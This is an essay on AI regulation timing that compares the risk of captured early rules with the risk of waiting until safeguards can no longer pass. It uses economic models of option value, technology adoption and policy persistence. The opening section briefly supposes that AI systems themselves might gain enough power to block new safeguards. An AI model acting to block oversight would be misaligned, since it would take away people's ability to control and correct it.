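# Captured AI rules or delayed safeguards: which mistake is harder to undo?

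## What are the two mistakes, and what would undoing each one involve?

Governments that plan to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) can make the mistake of acting too early or too late. Legislators who write rules early know little about the technology and rely on the companies that build it for advice. They may end up with a captured rule, one that the firms it governs have shaped to serve themselves at the public's expense. Legislators who wait for better evidence may find that they can no longer pass a safeguard, meaning a binding rule or institution intended to prevent severe harm from AI or to keep people in control of major decisions. By then, some companies, governments, other groups or even AI systems may have gained enough political or economic power through AI to stop a new safeguard, either in the legislature or during enforcement. The blocking point is the time after which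 these AI-empowered actors can do so.

A common argument is that delaying safeguards is the worse mistake because it can't be undone. A legislature can amend a bad law, though doing so will hurt reformers politically, but if it delays a safeguard until passing it is no longer possible, there is no law to amend. On this view, society should act early and accept some capture.

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes how the block could arise. With an established technology, a government can simply impose the right rules before the industry grows strong. Nobody yet knows the right rules for AI, and people learn about its harms mostly by using it. That use also makes the industry grow and gain political influence, which weakens the government's ability to act on the evidence. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds obstacles that have little to do with lobbying, such as untracked chips and dangerous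 models whose deletion nobody could verify. On this account, governments may recognize the threshold only after crossing it.

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, applied similar reasoning to an actual bill, New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. The bill would require developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Critics said its terms were vague and its enforcement weak. Salib, who thinks many AI regulations are misguided, replied that such complaints could be made about any law, and that rejecting this bill would probably lead to a worse one or none. If bad state laws began to spread, Congress could still override them through preemption.

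The opposite view starts from how seldom legislatures fix their own mistakes. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think policymakers are far more likely to err by rushing than by delaying. Once a statute is in force, firms rebuild their business around it, compliance work creates groups with a stake in keeping it, and inertia also helps keep it in place. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise describes capture as the "subtler and more enduring danger" that hasty lawmakers create for the public.

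Opponents of early rules also believe that there is time. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, dates from the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Ball argued that waiting would be fatal only if three things were all true. Models would have to leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, they would have to be out of control, and policymakers would have to do nothing during the 6 to 18 months in which this happened. He found the last especially hard to believe. The federal government took sweeping control of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and in his view it could seize a laboratory's computers under the Defense Production Act, a law on directing private industry for national security. Ball's argument addresses the worry that the government wouldn't care enough to act. Callander worries that it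 would try to act and lose to lobbyists, and the pandemic is weak evidence about that because the threat was a virus rather than an industry that could lobby.

### What counts as capture

The idea of capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, although his famous article never used the phrase "regulatory capture," as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In that 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." The state can coerce, which no private firm may do, and an industry can use that power by seeking subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, or price controls that keep prices up. Voters lose from such deals but seldom stop them, because voting on every such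 issue would be far too burdensome.

Much of Stigler's evidence concerned who gained. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the federal agency that controlled entry to the airline business, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, state weight limits on trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads ran long hauls, on which trucks hardly competed.

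Carpenter and Moss object to the step from gain to purpose. Almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, so a scholar who goes looking for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore reserve the word for regulation that is repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

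- say what the public interest would require, in terms that evidence could contradict;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Federal workplace standards limited cotton dust in textile mills, and the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied. He inferred that they liked the rule because its cost kept newcomers out. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also survive through inertia, through the many vetoes in American lawmaking, or because the public likes it. They regard the CAB as the nearest thing to a proven case of capture, but think even there the evidence of intent is too weak to meet their test. They concede that so strict a test may miss some real capture, but they think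 false alarms are the more common error at present. A contributor to ProMarket's series on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article rejected his generalization outright, and held that what regulators believe about a rule's consequences nearly always matters a great deal.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the rule's benefit, but the rule still does more good than harm. A weakly captured AI rule would therefore still be better than none. The case against acting early requires either strong capture or a weakly captured rule that prevents a better one.

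Capture can also be what they call corrosive, meaning that industry influence loosens rules or makes them ineffective. An industry may want no new law at all, and if it gets its way, it has caused the delay.

Most of the experts on American AI policy interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) feared this kind of capture, in which industry influence produces weak rules or none. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation; four of the interviews were with Europeans. The researchers approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI models. Only three interviewees discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of those doubted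 that it was happening. One of the two reasoned that developers had not yet commercialized their products successfully, a judgment about early 2024 that may no longer hold.

The experts most often named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. This means steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, for instance by presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9. Deference to technical and social standing came up in seven, as did company influence on the media. Still, most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The study relies on the informed opinions of a small, non-random sample, collected before any jurisdiction it covered was enforcing rules on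 such systems. It gives a reasonable account of how companies can influence policy, but does not measure how often they succeed.

A company's support for a rule does not prove capture either. Interviewees in Wei and colleagues gave several reasons why a firm might favor regulation, including concern for public safety and a desire to make rivals bear the cost of practices it already follows. Outside observers tend to be quicker to judge, but they disagree about whether industry-backed rules will be too heavy or too light. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, borrows the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists," in which sincere moralists and self-interested sellers back the same restriction. It warns that large AI firms could use the worries of safety advocates to load costs onto smaller competitors. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argues that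 a transparency mandate of the kind proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would undercut stronger state laws. A company's support for a bill is not enough to show which critic is right about it, and a rule that a company likes may also be good for everyone else.

### What it takes to undo a decision

"Reversible" can refer to how likely a decision is to be undone, how long that takes, how politically difficult it is, or how much damage remains afterwards. A decision can be reversible in some of these senses but not others. The CAB no longer exists, so its regime was reversible, but it was still shutting out new trunk airlines 33 years after its creation. The common argument is mainly about likelihood and, to a lesser extent, political difficulty. Dickinson and Frazier mostly mean time and lingering damage, so the two sides can both be right.

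Repealing a rule does not return a market to its earlier state. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make US banks safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that the Act's high costs led many smaller banks to exit. How many would have left anyway is open to dispute, but the example applies whether or not the Act is a case of capture. Repeal would help new small banks, but it would not bring back the ones that closed or were sold.

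A late law has a similar weakness. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described the "Uber model", in which a company disrupts the taxi commissions, which then have to legalize it. A city that legislates at that point is bargaining with a company that already has the riders and drivers. Another interviewee recalled racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. Rules against discrimination already existed, but enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply them, in some cases for about ten years. Meanwhile, the industry had built its systems without the old protections. These are anecdotes from two people, and neither company was beyond the reach of law, but they show that a government can have a law without having power over what it regulates.

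### The four cases and what they depend on

Early action can turn out well or badly, and so can waiting.

| Choice and outcome | What society has | What correction would take |
|---|---|---|
| Act early, sound rule | Protection before the worst harms | Ordinary amendment as evidence comes in |
| Act early, captured rule | A rule that favors the firms, perhaps with some protection left in it | A majority willing to defeat the firms that profit from it |
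| Wait, still able to act | A better-informed rule, after some harm in the meantime | Less revision later, if the evidence was good |
| Wait, blocked | No safeguard, or one that nobody can enforce | Reducing the blockers' power first, if anyone can |

The common argument compares the second row with the fourth and leaves out the other two. How often each choice leads to its bad outcome matters as much as how bad that outcome is. Waiting has a downside in the third row as well. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) likens waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and counts inaction as a decision that shapes what follows. That downside has to be weighed against whatever people learn during the delay, which economists would count as part of the delay's option value, the value of keeping later choices open.

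Which choice is safer depends on three facts. One is how long captured rules last relative to the pace of the technology. Salib observes that language models went from useless curiosities to elite programmers in about four years. A captured rule that took ten years to repeal might count as reversible by the standards of regulatory history, yet still have been in force for the whole period in which a better rule would have mattered.

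Another is whether a blocking point exists. Callander gives a theoretical reason to expect one and cites the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle, as a warning. Large donations do not amount to a veto, though, and he calls the problem hard but not intractable.

The remaining question is whether the two mistakes are independent, and each side makes an awkward assumption about this. Those who would act early expect a future legislature to overcome the companies when it repeals a captured rule, but fear that it could not overcome them to pass a safeguard. Those who would wait describe a legislature that is too slow to repeal a bad law but quick enough to write a good one in an emergency. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, grants that the leading AI firms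 could have great influence over politics and regulation. A firm with enough influence to write the early rule may also have enough to prevent its repeal and block the next rule. Callander's remedy includes creating a dedicated AI agency before the industry is strong, though he accepts that the industry might capture it. Such an agency could delay the point at which the industry can block regulation or, if captured, bring it forward.

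## When is it worth waiting to learn before regulating AI?

Both sides of the argument over AI rules can draw on an economic theory about when to delay an irreversible decision. The theory grew out of a question about land development. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that too many projects pass this test when development is permanent and its consequences will become clearer with time. Building now gives up the chance to use what people will learn, and the test doesn't count that loss. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and named it the irreversibility effect.

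### A two-period example

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a simple example. An irreversible project costs $1 million and will turn out to be worth either $4 million or nothing, with equal probability. The owner can build it this year or wait until next year, when everyone will know its value. Suppose also that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

| Choice | If the project is worth 4 | If it is worth nothing | Average |
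|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Wait, then build only if it is worth 4 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | 2.7 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Building now has a positive expected return, so it passes the usual test for an investment. Waiting is still better, because an owner who waits never pays to build a project that fails.

Most of the 1.35 has nothing to do with learning. An owner who waited and learned nothing could still build next year and expect 0.9. The remaining 0.45 comes from the information, and Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it in a form that comes to this:

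QOV = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

Here θ is the unknown fact, B(0, θ) is the present value of leaving the land alone in the second period, B(1, θ) is the present value of developing it then, and E means the average over the possible values of θ. The left-hand term assumes the owner learns θ before choosing the better course, while the right-hand term assumes the owner must choose using averages alone. With the numbers above, the formula gives 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45. The result can never be negative, because the owner can ignore what they learn.

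Under Traeger's decision rule, the owner should build now only if the expected return exceeds the quasi-option value plus what the delayed project would be worth without any learning. In the example, 1 is less than 0.45 + 0.9, so the owner waits. But if a dollar next year were worth only 60 cents today, waiting would be worth 0.9 and building now would be better, even though the information would still be worth 0.3. Advocates of waiting sometimes overlook that it can have value without being the best choice.

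Quasi-option value differs from the option value used in finance, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought to a wide audience in 1994. Fisher believed they were the same, but Traeger explains, following a correction by two other economists, that they aren't. Quasi-option value measures what the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much better off the owner is for being able to wait at all, which in the example is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35. Waiting is the right choice when the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, but a positive quasi-option value is not enough to show that.

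Both measures depend on the outcome being uncertain, the act being hard to reverse, and people learning something by waiting. If the owner could get the money back after a failure, there would be no reason to delay building. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if nobody will know more next year. How much it gains otherwise has to be measured, and the few estimates vary a good deal. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered far less than getting the ordinary valuations right. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The compensation they wanted for giving up another year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

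### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Pindyck (1998) pointed out in the working paper *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, published in 2000, that a government deciding whether to regulate pollution has to weigh two irreversible effects, while Arrow and Fisher's owner faces only one. Regulation forces firms to spend money they can't recover, for example on scrubbers for coal plants, which is a reason to wait until the government is surer that it needs the rule. Pollution can also do damage that lasts for decades or forever, which is a reason to act before the government is sure. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can favor regulating too early or too late.

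Pindyck's numerical example shows how much this can matter. A pollutant builds up in the environment, and about 2% of it disappears each year. Each ton currently does $20 of damage a year, but that figure fluctuates randomly, so nobody can be sure what it will be in ten years. Ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year would cost society $2 billion, none of which it could recover.

The ordinary test would favor the policy once damage passed $16 a ton. At $20, the benefits are worth $2.5 billion, $500 million more than the cost. Pindyck would still wait until damage reaches $32. Adopting the policy at $20 gains society that $500 million but gives up the option to adopt it later, which is worth about $780 million.

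His formula multiplies the ordinary threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. In this example γ is 2, so the threshold doubles. If the damage figure were twice as volatile, the threshold would rise to about $60. Lasting damage, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If the pollutant never disappeared, the formula would give about $21 instead of $32, which is still too high to justify acting at $20.

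In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty means more delay, because adopting a policy commits society to the whole future stream of costs, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions. He says this result depends on how irreversible policies really are. He thinks they often are irreversible, and cites the Clean Air Act, but he concedes that treating every dollar as sunk may be extreme. Charles Kolstad, whose work Pindyck reviews, found that if adopting a policy involves no sunk cost and the pollution is permanent, then the faster people are learning, the less they should pollute at the start. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can justify either more or less pollution at the start.

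Both irreversibilities have counterparts in AI rules. The sunk cost of a rule includes the compliance systems that firms build, the small firms that close or sell themselves, and the political effort of passing it. Repeal recovers none of this, just as repealing Dodd-Frank would not bring back the banks in Peltzman's account. If a licensing regime drives out half the developers in a market, abolishing the license won't undo the damage, whereas the cost of publishing a safety protocol each year mostly stops when the duty ends. Pindyck's argument for waiting is therefore much stronger against such a licensing regime than against a publication duty like the one in New York's RAISE Act.

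The lasting damage from waiting includes any disaster that a rule would have prevented, plus the untracked chips and undeletable models that *The Closing Window* describes. Some of this damage accumulates like pollution. For example, each month without a chip registry adds more unrecorded chips.

Pindyck's models are a poor fit for AI if governments could lose the power to regulate it. In the models, society can always adopt the policy later, at the same cost per ton, however long it has waited. If there is a particular month in which governments lose that power over AI, a delay that includes that month does far more harm than the delay before it, and governments may not know which month it is. Pindyck's asymmetry between adopting a policy and waiting then no longer holds, because waiting can have consequences as permanent as any statute.

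### Not passing a bill as an option

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the finance version of the theory to AI bills. Rinehart starts from what people in technology policy call the pacing problem, the growing gap between what technology can do and what the law covers. He thinks that with new technologies it is often better to leave the gap open for a while than to try to close it, which is the usual response.

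A company has a real option when it has the right, but no obligation, to invest later. Rinehart argues that regulators are in the same position, since they can act now or "hold their authority in reserve" until they know more. They should therefore consider how much flexibility a new regulation would use up. He also thinks that waiting has fewer downsides than people suppose, because many laws already apply to AI. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level, and also points to discrimination cases, consumer protection and the power to recall products. He thinks the federal government should deal with speculative risks, rather than states through hurried bills, and he puts detecting existential risks ahead of preventing them.

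The point about existing law is a good one, because the more harm current law already prevents, the less society loses by delaying a new statute. Rinehart also acknowledges that the government's flexibility is bad for companies, which would like to know what the rules will be. He uses this to explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps. One federal law is easier to comply with than many state laws, so the company may mainly want to reduce its own risk.

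Rinehart's argument assumes that a bill is hard to repeal, since otherwise passing it would not reduce a legislature's flexibility. He leaves others to defend that premise. Dickinson and Frazier argue for it, and if they are right, the option to wait is worth something. But if a bad AI statute is easy to amend, a legislature can pass one and still respond to what it learns. People who say that captured rules can be reformed are in effect saying that the option to wait is worth very little.

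Waiting is also worthwhile only if it produces information. The companies that build advanced AI hold much of the evidence about it, and experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described firms withholding that evidence or releasing it selectively. Rinehart favors detection, which requires someone with the right to inspect what companies hold. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents would supply some of the evidence he wants to wait for, so the wish to learn is a reason to pass that kind of law early.

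Rinehart does not discuss when the option to regulate later might expire, and this is the largest gap in the argument. A financial option is a contract that the other party must honor until a stated date, but a legislature that waits has no such guarantee. Its successors will have to find the votes to act, against opponents who may be richer and better organized by then. If AI-empowered actors can also stop enforcement, the existing laws Rinehart lists may not offer much protection either.

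Even a moderate risk that the option to build will expire can make waiting the worse choice. If there is a one-in-three chance that somebody will be able to stop the owner of Traeger's project from building next year, the value of waiting falls from 1.35 to 0.9. The owner would learn just as much by waiting, but a third of the time couldn't use the information. Building now, at a value of 1, is then the better choice.

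This supports early rules only up to a point. If an option to build is certain to expire, its owner has to build now or never, and should build only if the project is expected to make a profit. Similarly, a closing window for regulation removes a reason to delay, but it doesn't justify a rule that does more harm than good. The exception would be a poor rule that keeps later choices open, for instance by creating an agency that can write better ones.

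### Delaying the technology instead

Rinehart treats passing a statute as the irreversible act and the spread of AI as a background condition. If the spread of AI is treated as irreversible instead, the same theory recommends delaying AI. Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a model on that basis in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023).

In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology. Then a new technology arrives that grows faster and that every sector could use. It may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors. The damage in each sector is proportional to how capable the technology has become. After a disaster, society would want every sector to return to the old technology, but some can't. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop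 using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

People learn only from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster makes one a little less likely ever to come, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. A planner who cares about everyone then has to decide when each sector should switch. In the version where the two technologies suit all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

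Q_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is what the sector gains this year, the quality of the new technology minus the quality of the old. The right side starts with the risk of getting trapped, which is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind (μ), times the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so (λ), times the chance that the sector can't go back (η). The brackets contain what a trapped sector loses for good, which is the output of the old technology and the damage (δ) in excess of what the new one produces. Both are streams of future losses, discounted at the rate ρ and growing at the rates g_O and g_N.

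It follows that adoption should be gradual, beginning in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and should speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, it also follows that a faster-growing technology should in the end spread more slowly. Damage grows along with capability, so the potential loss rises quickly. And when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so delaying a few years at the start gives up relatively little.

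Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and an expected 20 years until the disaster if it is. They assume that half of all sectors can't switch back and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. Their formula also implies that, at 2.6% growth, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, because the new technology starts out no better than the old and there is little to gain from the risk early on. Meanwhile, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

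These figures shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses, and they say the right values are hugely uncertain. They also assume that society is indifferent to risk as such and that regulation can't make the technology safer to use. If it could, they note, faster adoption might be best.

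Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis of private firms is more relevant to when to regulate. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platform, so a sector that should adopt last may be among the first. A tax on use can correct this, but only if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. A single rate can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while letting other sectors use it. They prove that some such ban is always better than no regulation, provided that firms in every sector ignore part of the damage.

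So delaying the use of AI requires a government to regulate it early. Option value counts against early rules in Rinehart's essay but is the reason for them in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The mathematics is much the same, but the two differ in which act they treat as hard to reverse, a factual question that can't be answered from the theory.

### Learning about harms through use

The economist Joshua Gans accepts most of this framework but disputes its assumption about how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that hasn't adopted AI at all learns about its dangers as fast as one that has adopted it everywhere. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning, since it resembles testing a product before anybody buys it. Callander's argument instead assumes learning by doing, in which people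 discover the harms only through use.

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, the government chooses how widely society will use AI, which then produces a benefit and perhaps also a larger harm. If the harm exists, wider use makes it more likely to appear. What the government learns by the second period therefore ranges from nothing, with no adoption, to certainty about whether the harm exists, with full adoption.

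Gans uses symbols, but numbers make the logic easier to see. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, a harm of 3, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If the probability of harm is 35%, the average harm exceeds the benefit by 0.05 per period, and a government that could never learn anything would not allow AI.

A government that learns whether AI is safe by using it, and can withdraw it afterwards, should allow it everywhere at once. The government expects to lose 0.05 in the first period, but it has a 65% chance of discovering that AI is safe and keeping the benefit. Otherwise it will shut AI down. Its expected net gain over the whole time is about 0.54. In this case a pause would be less cautious in one sense, because the government would learn nothing from it.

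If the government can't withdraw AI, full adoption means putting up with any harm in both periods, with an expected loss of about 0.10. The government should then start with a little under half of full adoption and expand if no harm appears. That is still more than it would allow if it could not learn. A more optimistic government, which initially puts the probability of harm at 25%, would adopt AI fully if it could not learn, but should hold back about a fifth in the first period when adoption is permanent and people learn by doing.

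Gans summarizes how the chance to learn should change adoption in the first period, compared with a world in which nobody learns:

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. The view that governments should let AI spread and regulate once problems appear belongs in the top left. It assumes that using AI reveals its harms and that governments will then be able to withdraw or restrain it.

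Which kind of learning applies probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works where a product behaves the same way in testing as in use, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It works less well when the effect depends on how people respond. Researchers might find in a test that a chatbot makes school assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the new ways of studying that develop over several years. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and then change how millions of people behave. Gans says it would be difficult to rank the two kinds of learning overall, and does not try to.

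Learning by doing looks much less attractive for the large-scale disasters that the RAISE Act is meant to prevent. In Gans's model, society learns that AI is harmful only by suffering the harm at least once. If the harm in the numerical example were 100 instead of 3, full adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below about 2%, even if society were completely free to withdraw AI afterwards. For the most severe risks, the argument for learning by doing applies only if people are already nearly certain that the technology is safe.

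Gans also suggests ways for governments to make it easier to act on what people learn. They could spend now on social security, education and cybersecurity to reduce harms that may appear later. They could license private regulators who compete to meet government targets, as Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed, though Gans notes that these regulators might also be prone to capture. And they could fund several designs of AI system, so that a safer one is available if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the choice of reactor and the industry kept it when other designs might have been safer.

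### A regulator who loses the power to act

Neither model includes a regulator who learns that AI is harmful but can't act on it. In Gans's reversible case, AI use drops to zero once the government gets its warning. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner ends use of the technology in every sector that can switch back. Some sectors are stuck with it, but no company lobbies to keep using it, takes the regulator to court or pays for an election campaign. Gans explicitly leaves the concentration of market and political power outside the scope of his paper. He doubts that learning about the technology would do much to prevent such concentration, but adds that the concentration might affect how useful learning is for dealing with other harms.

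In his own model, the effect could be large. The government that sees a 35% chance of harm and believes it can withdraw AI later allows full adoption and expects to gain 0.54. But by the second period, the companies may have become strong enough to keep AI in use whatever the evidence shows, which is roughly what Callander fears. If so, adoption was irreversible all along, and the government's choice carried an expected loss of 0.10. Widespread use would show the government whether AI is harmful, but it would also give the companies the means to resist withdrawal.

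Acemoglu and Lensman's model could represent some of this through η, the chance that a sector can't go back after adopting a technology, but η in the model doesn't depend on how far the technology has spread. If political resistance traps a sector, η should rise as the industry grows, and each sector that adopts AI would make it harder for the others to go back. That would be another reason to adopt AI slowly.

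The models also leave out captured rules. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal tax changes continuously as beliefs change, and it eventually falls to zero if people learn fast enough, as they do in the numerical example. The ban on dangerous sectors also ends when it should. In the model, no firm tries to extend the ban to keep rivals out, and no legislature is too busy to repeal the tax. Gans's government can likewise change course between periods at no political cost. A government can use both models to decide how fast to let AI spread if it will always be free to change its mind, but the dispute about early rules is largely about whether it will have that freedom.

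## How hard is it to undo a captured rule?

Bad policies often outlive the reasons for them, and the usual explanation is that the people who benefit organize to defend them. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995 working paper, published in a journal in 1999) points out a gap in this explanation. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they are presumably strong enough to win it, so they would have it today even if no earlier legislature had passed it. So to show that a captured AI rule would be hard to undo, someone has to explain how passing it changes the politics afterwards. Economists have found several ways this can happen, and each applies to a different kind of rule.

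### Benefits that later owners pay for

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why many government programs that seem designed to help an industry don't appear to make the people in it any better off. He argued that the people already in the industry when a program began took the whole gain.

Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each license brings its owner an extra $50,000 a year. If investors expect a return of 5%, the license is worth $1 million. Drivers who got theirs free are $1 million richer. When they retire, they sell to newcomers, for whom the extra $50,000 a year is only a normal return on the $1 million they paid. The newcomers have gained nothing from the rule, but each would lose $1 million if the city repealed it. They will fight repeal as hard as the original owners would have, and with a more sympathetic case.

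The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reports that a New York City taxi medallion, the license to operate a cab, sold for $1.26 million after medallion values had risen more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013.

Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, thinks that governments can abandon most bad economic policies but that restrictive licensing is an exception. Phasing it out doesn't help much, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. He praises a Dublin scheme that gave new licenses to established operators, who could sell them to entrants to recover part of their loss. The Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* goes further and argues that there is no fair way out.

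Governments do sometimes undo a captured rule, fairly or not. Ireland removed its limit on taxi numbers in 2000, after a court ruled against it. In large American cities, Uber and its competitors used new technology to take away most of the value of such limits without any repeal. Living Economics, a teaching website, describes a near collapse of the taxi medallion market by 2015, with lenders foreclosing on owners whose medallions were worth less than their loans. New technology could weaken an AI rule too. For example, a license to train models above a certain size would be worth little if much smaller models became just as capable.

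Tullock's trap requires a scarce asset that people can buy and sell. A limited number of permits to train large models would qualify, since anyone who bought shares in a permitted company would have paid for the permit in the share price. A duty to publish a safety protocol creates no such asset.

### Investments that depend on the rule

Coate and Morris offer a different explanation, which applies even without a license. When a policy favors some line of business, firms spend money to move into it. They can't get that money back, so they will pay more to keep the policy than they would have paid to obtain it.

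Their model has one firm, two lines of business, and a politician who accepts contributions but also cares about the country's total wealth. They use symbols, so the numbers here are only an example. The firm earns 10 in its ordinary business. In the favored business it would earn 13 with the policy and 7 without it. Switching businesses costs 2 in either direction. The policy costs the public 8. The politician will sacrifice 2 units of national wealth to gain 1 for himself.

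| | Firm still in its ordinary business | Firm already in the favored business |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm would pay for the policy | 1 | 5 |
| Loss of national wealth if the policy is in force | 7 | 3 |
| Least the politician would accept | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Outcome | No policy | Policy stays |

A firm that hasn't moved would gain 3 from the policy but has to spend 2 on moving to benefit from it, so it would offer up to 1 for the policy. A firm that has already moved would offer up to 5, because the policy lets it keep the 3 and avoid spending 2 to move back. The difference between the two offers is always twice the cost of moving. The politician also becomes cheaper to persuade once the firm has moved, because ending the policy would make the country bear the cost of another move. The firm in the right-hand column has no more political skill than the one on the left and faces the same politician,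 and differs only in having already invested.

If moving cost nothing, the two columns would be identical and past policy wouldn't matter. Coate and Morris therefore expect policies to last longer where firms have sunk more money into them. This could explain Dickinson and Frazier's claim that firms rebuild their business around a statute. It is also consistent with what happened in textiles, where large firms accepted the cotton dust standard once they had paid to comply.

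The model depends heavily on the assumption that only the firm lobbies. Coate and Morris acknowledge that if citizens were organized enough to make their own offers, the politician would never adopt a policy that made the country poorer. The public is seldom that organized, but AI companies have organized opponents, including safety groups, smaller developers and businesses that buy AI services. A captured rule that badly hurts one of these groups should be easier to repeal than one that hurts everybody a little.

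Coate and Morris also find that the expectation that a policy will persist can do harm before any rule exists. A politician who foresees that a policy will outlast its purpose may refuse to introduce it, even if it would benefit everyone in the short run. People who favor waiting can cite this as a reason for caution, but it also means that fear of permanent rules does harm, because legislators will turn down some useful temporary ones.

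### Winners who can't be identified in advance

Repeal can fail even when no lobby opposes it and most people would benefit. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show how in *Resistance to Reform*, using an example that works out as follows for 100 voters.

Forty of the 100 people work in trades that a reform would help, and each would gain $200. The other 60 work in trades that would shrink. Of these, 20 would move to the growing trades and also gain $200, while 40 would lose $200. The reform would benefit 60 people and harm 40, for a total gain of $4,000, and it would pass if everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose.

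Now suppose the 60 know that 20 of them will gain but not which 20. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing $200, for an average loss of about $67. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 votes to 40. The voters are neither irrational nor especially cautious, and they all know that a majority would be glad of the reform afterwards.

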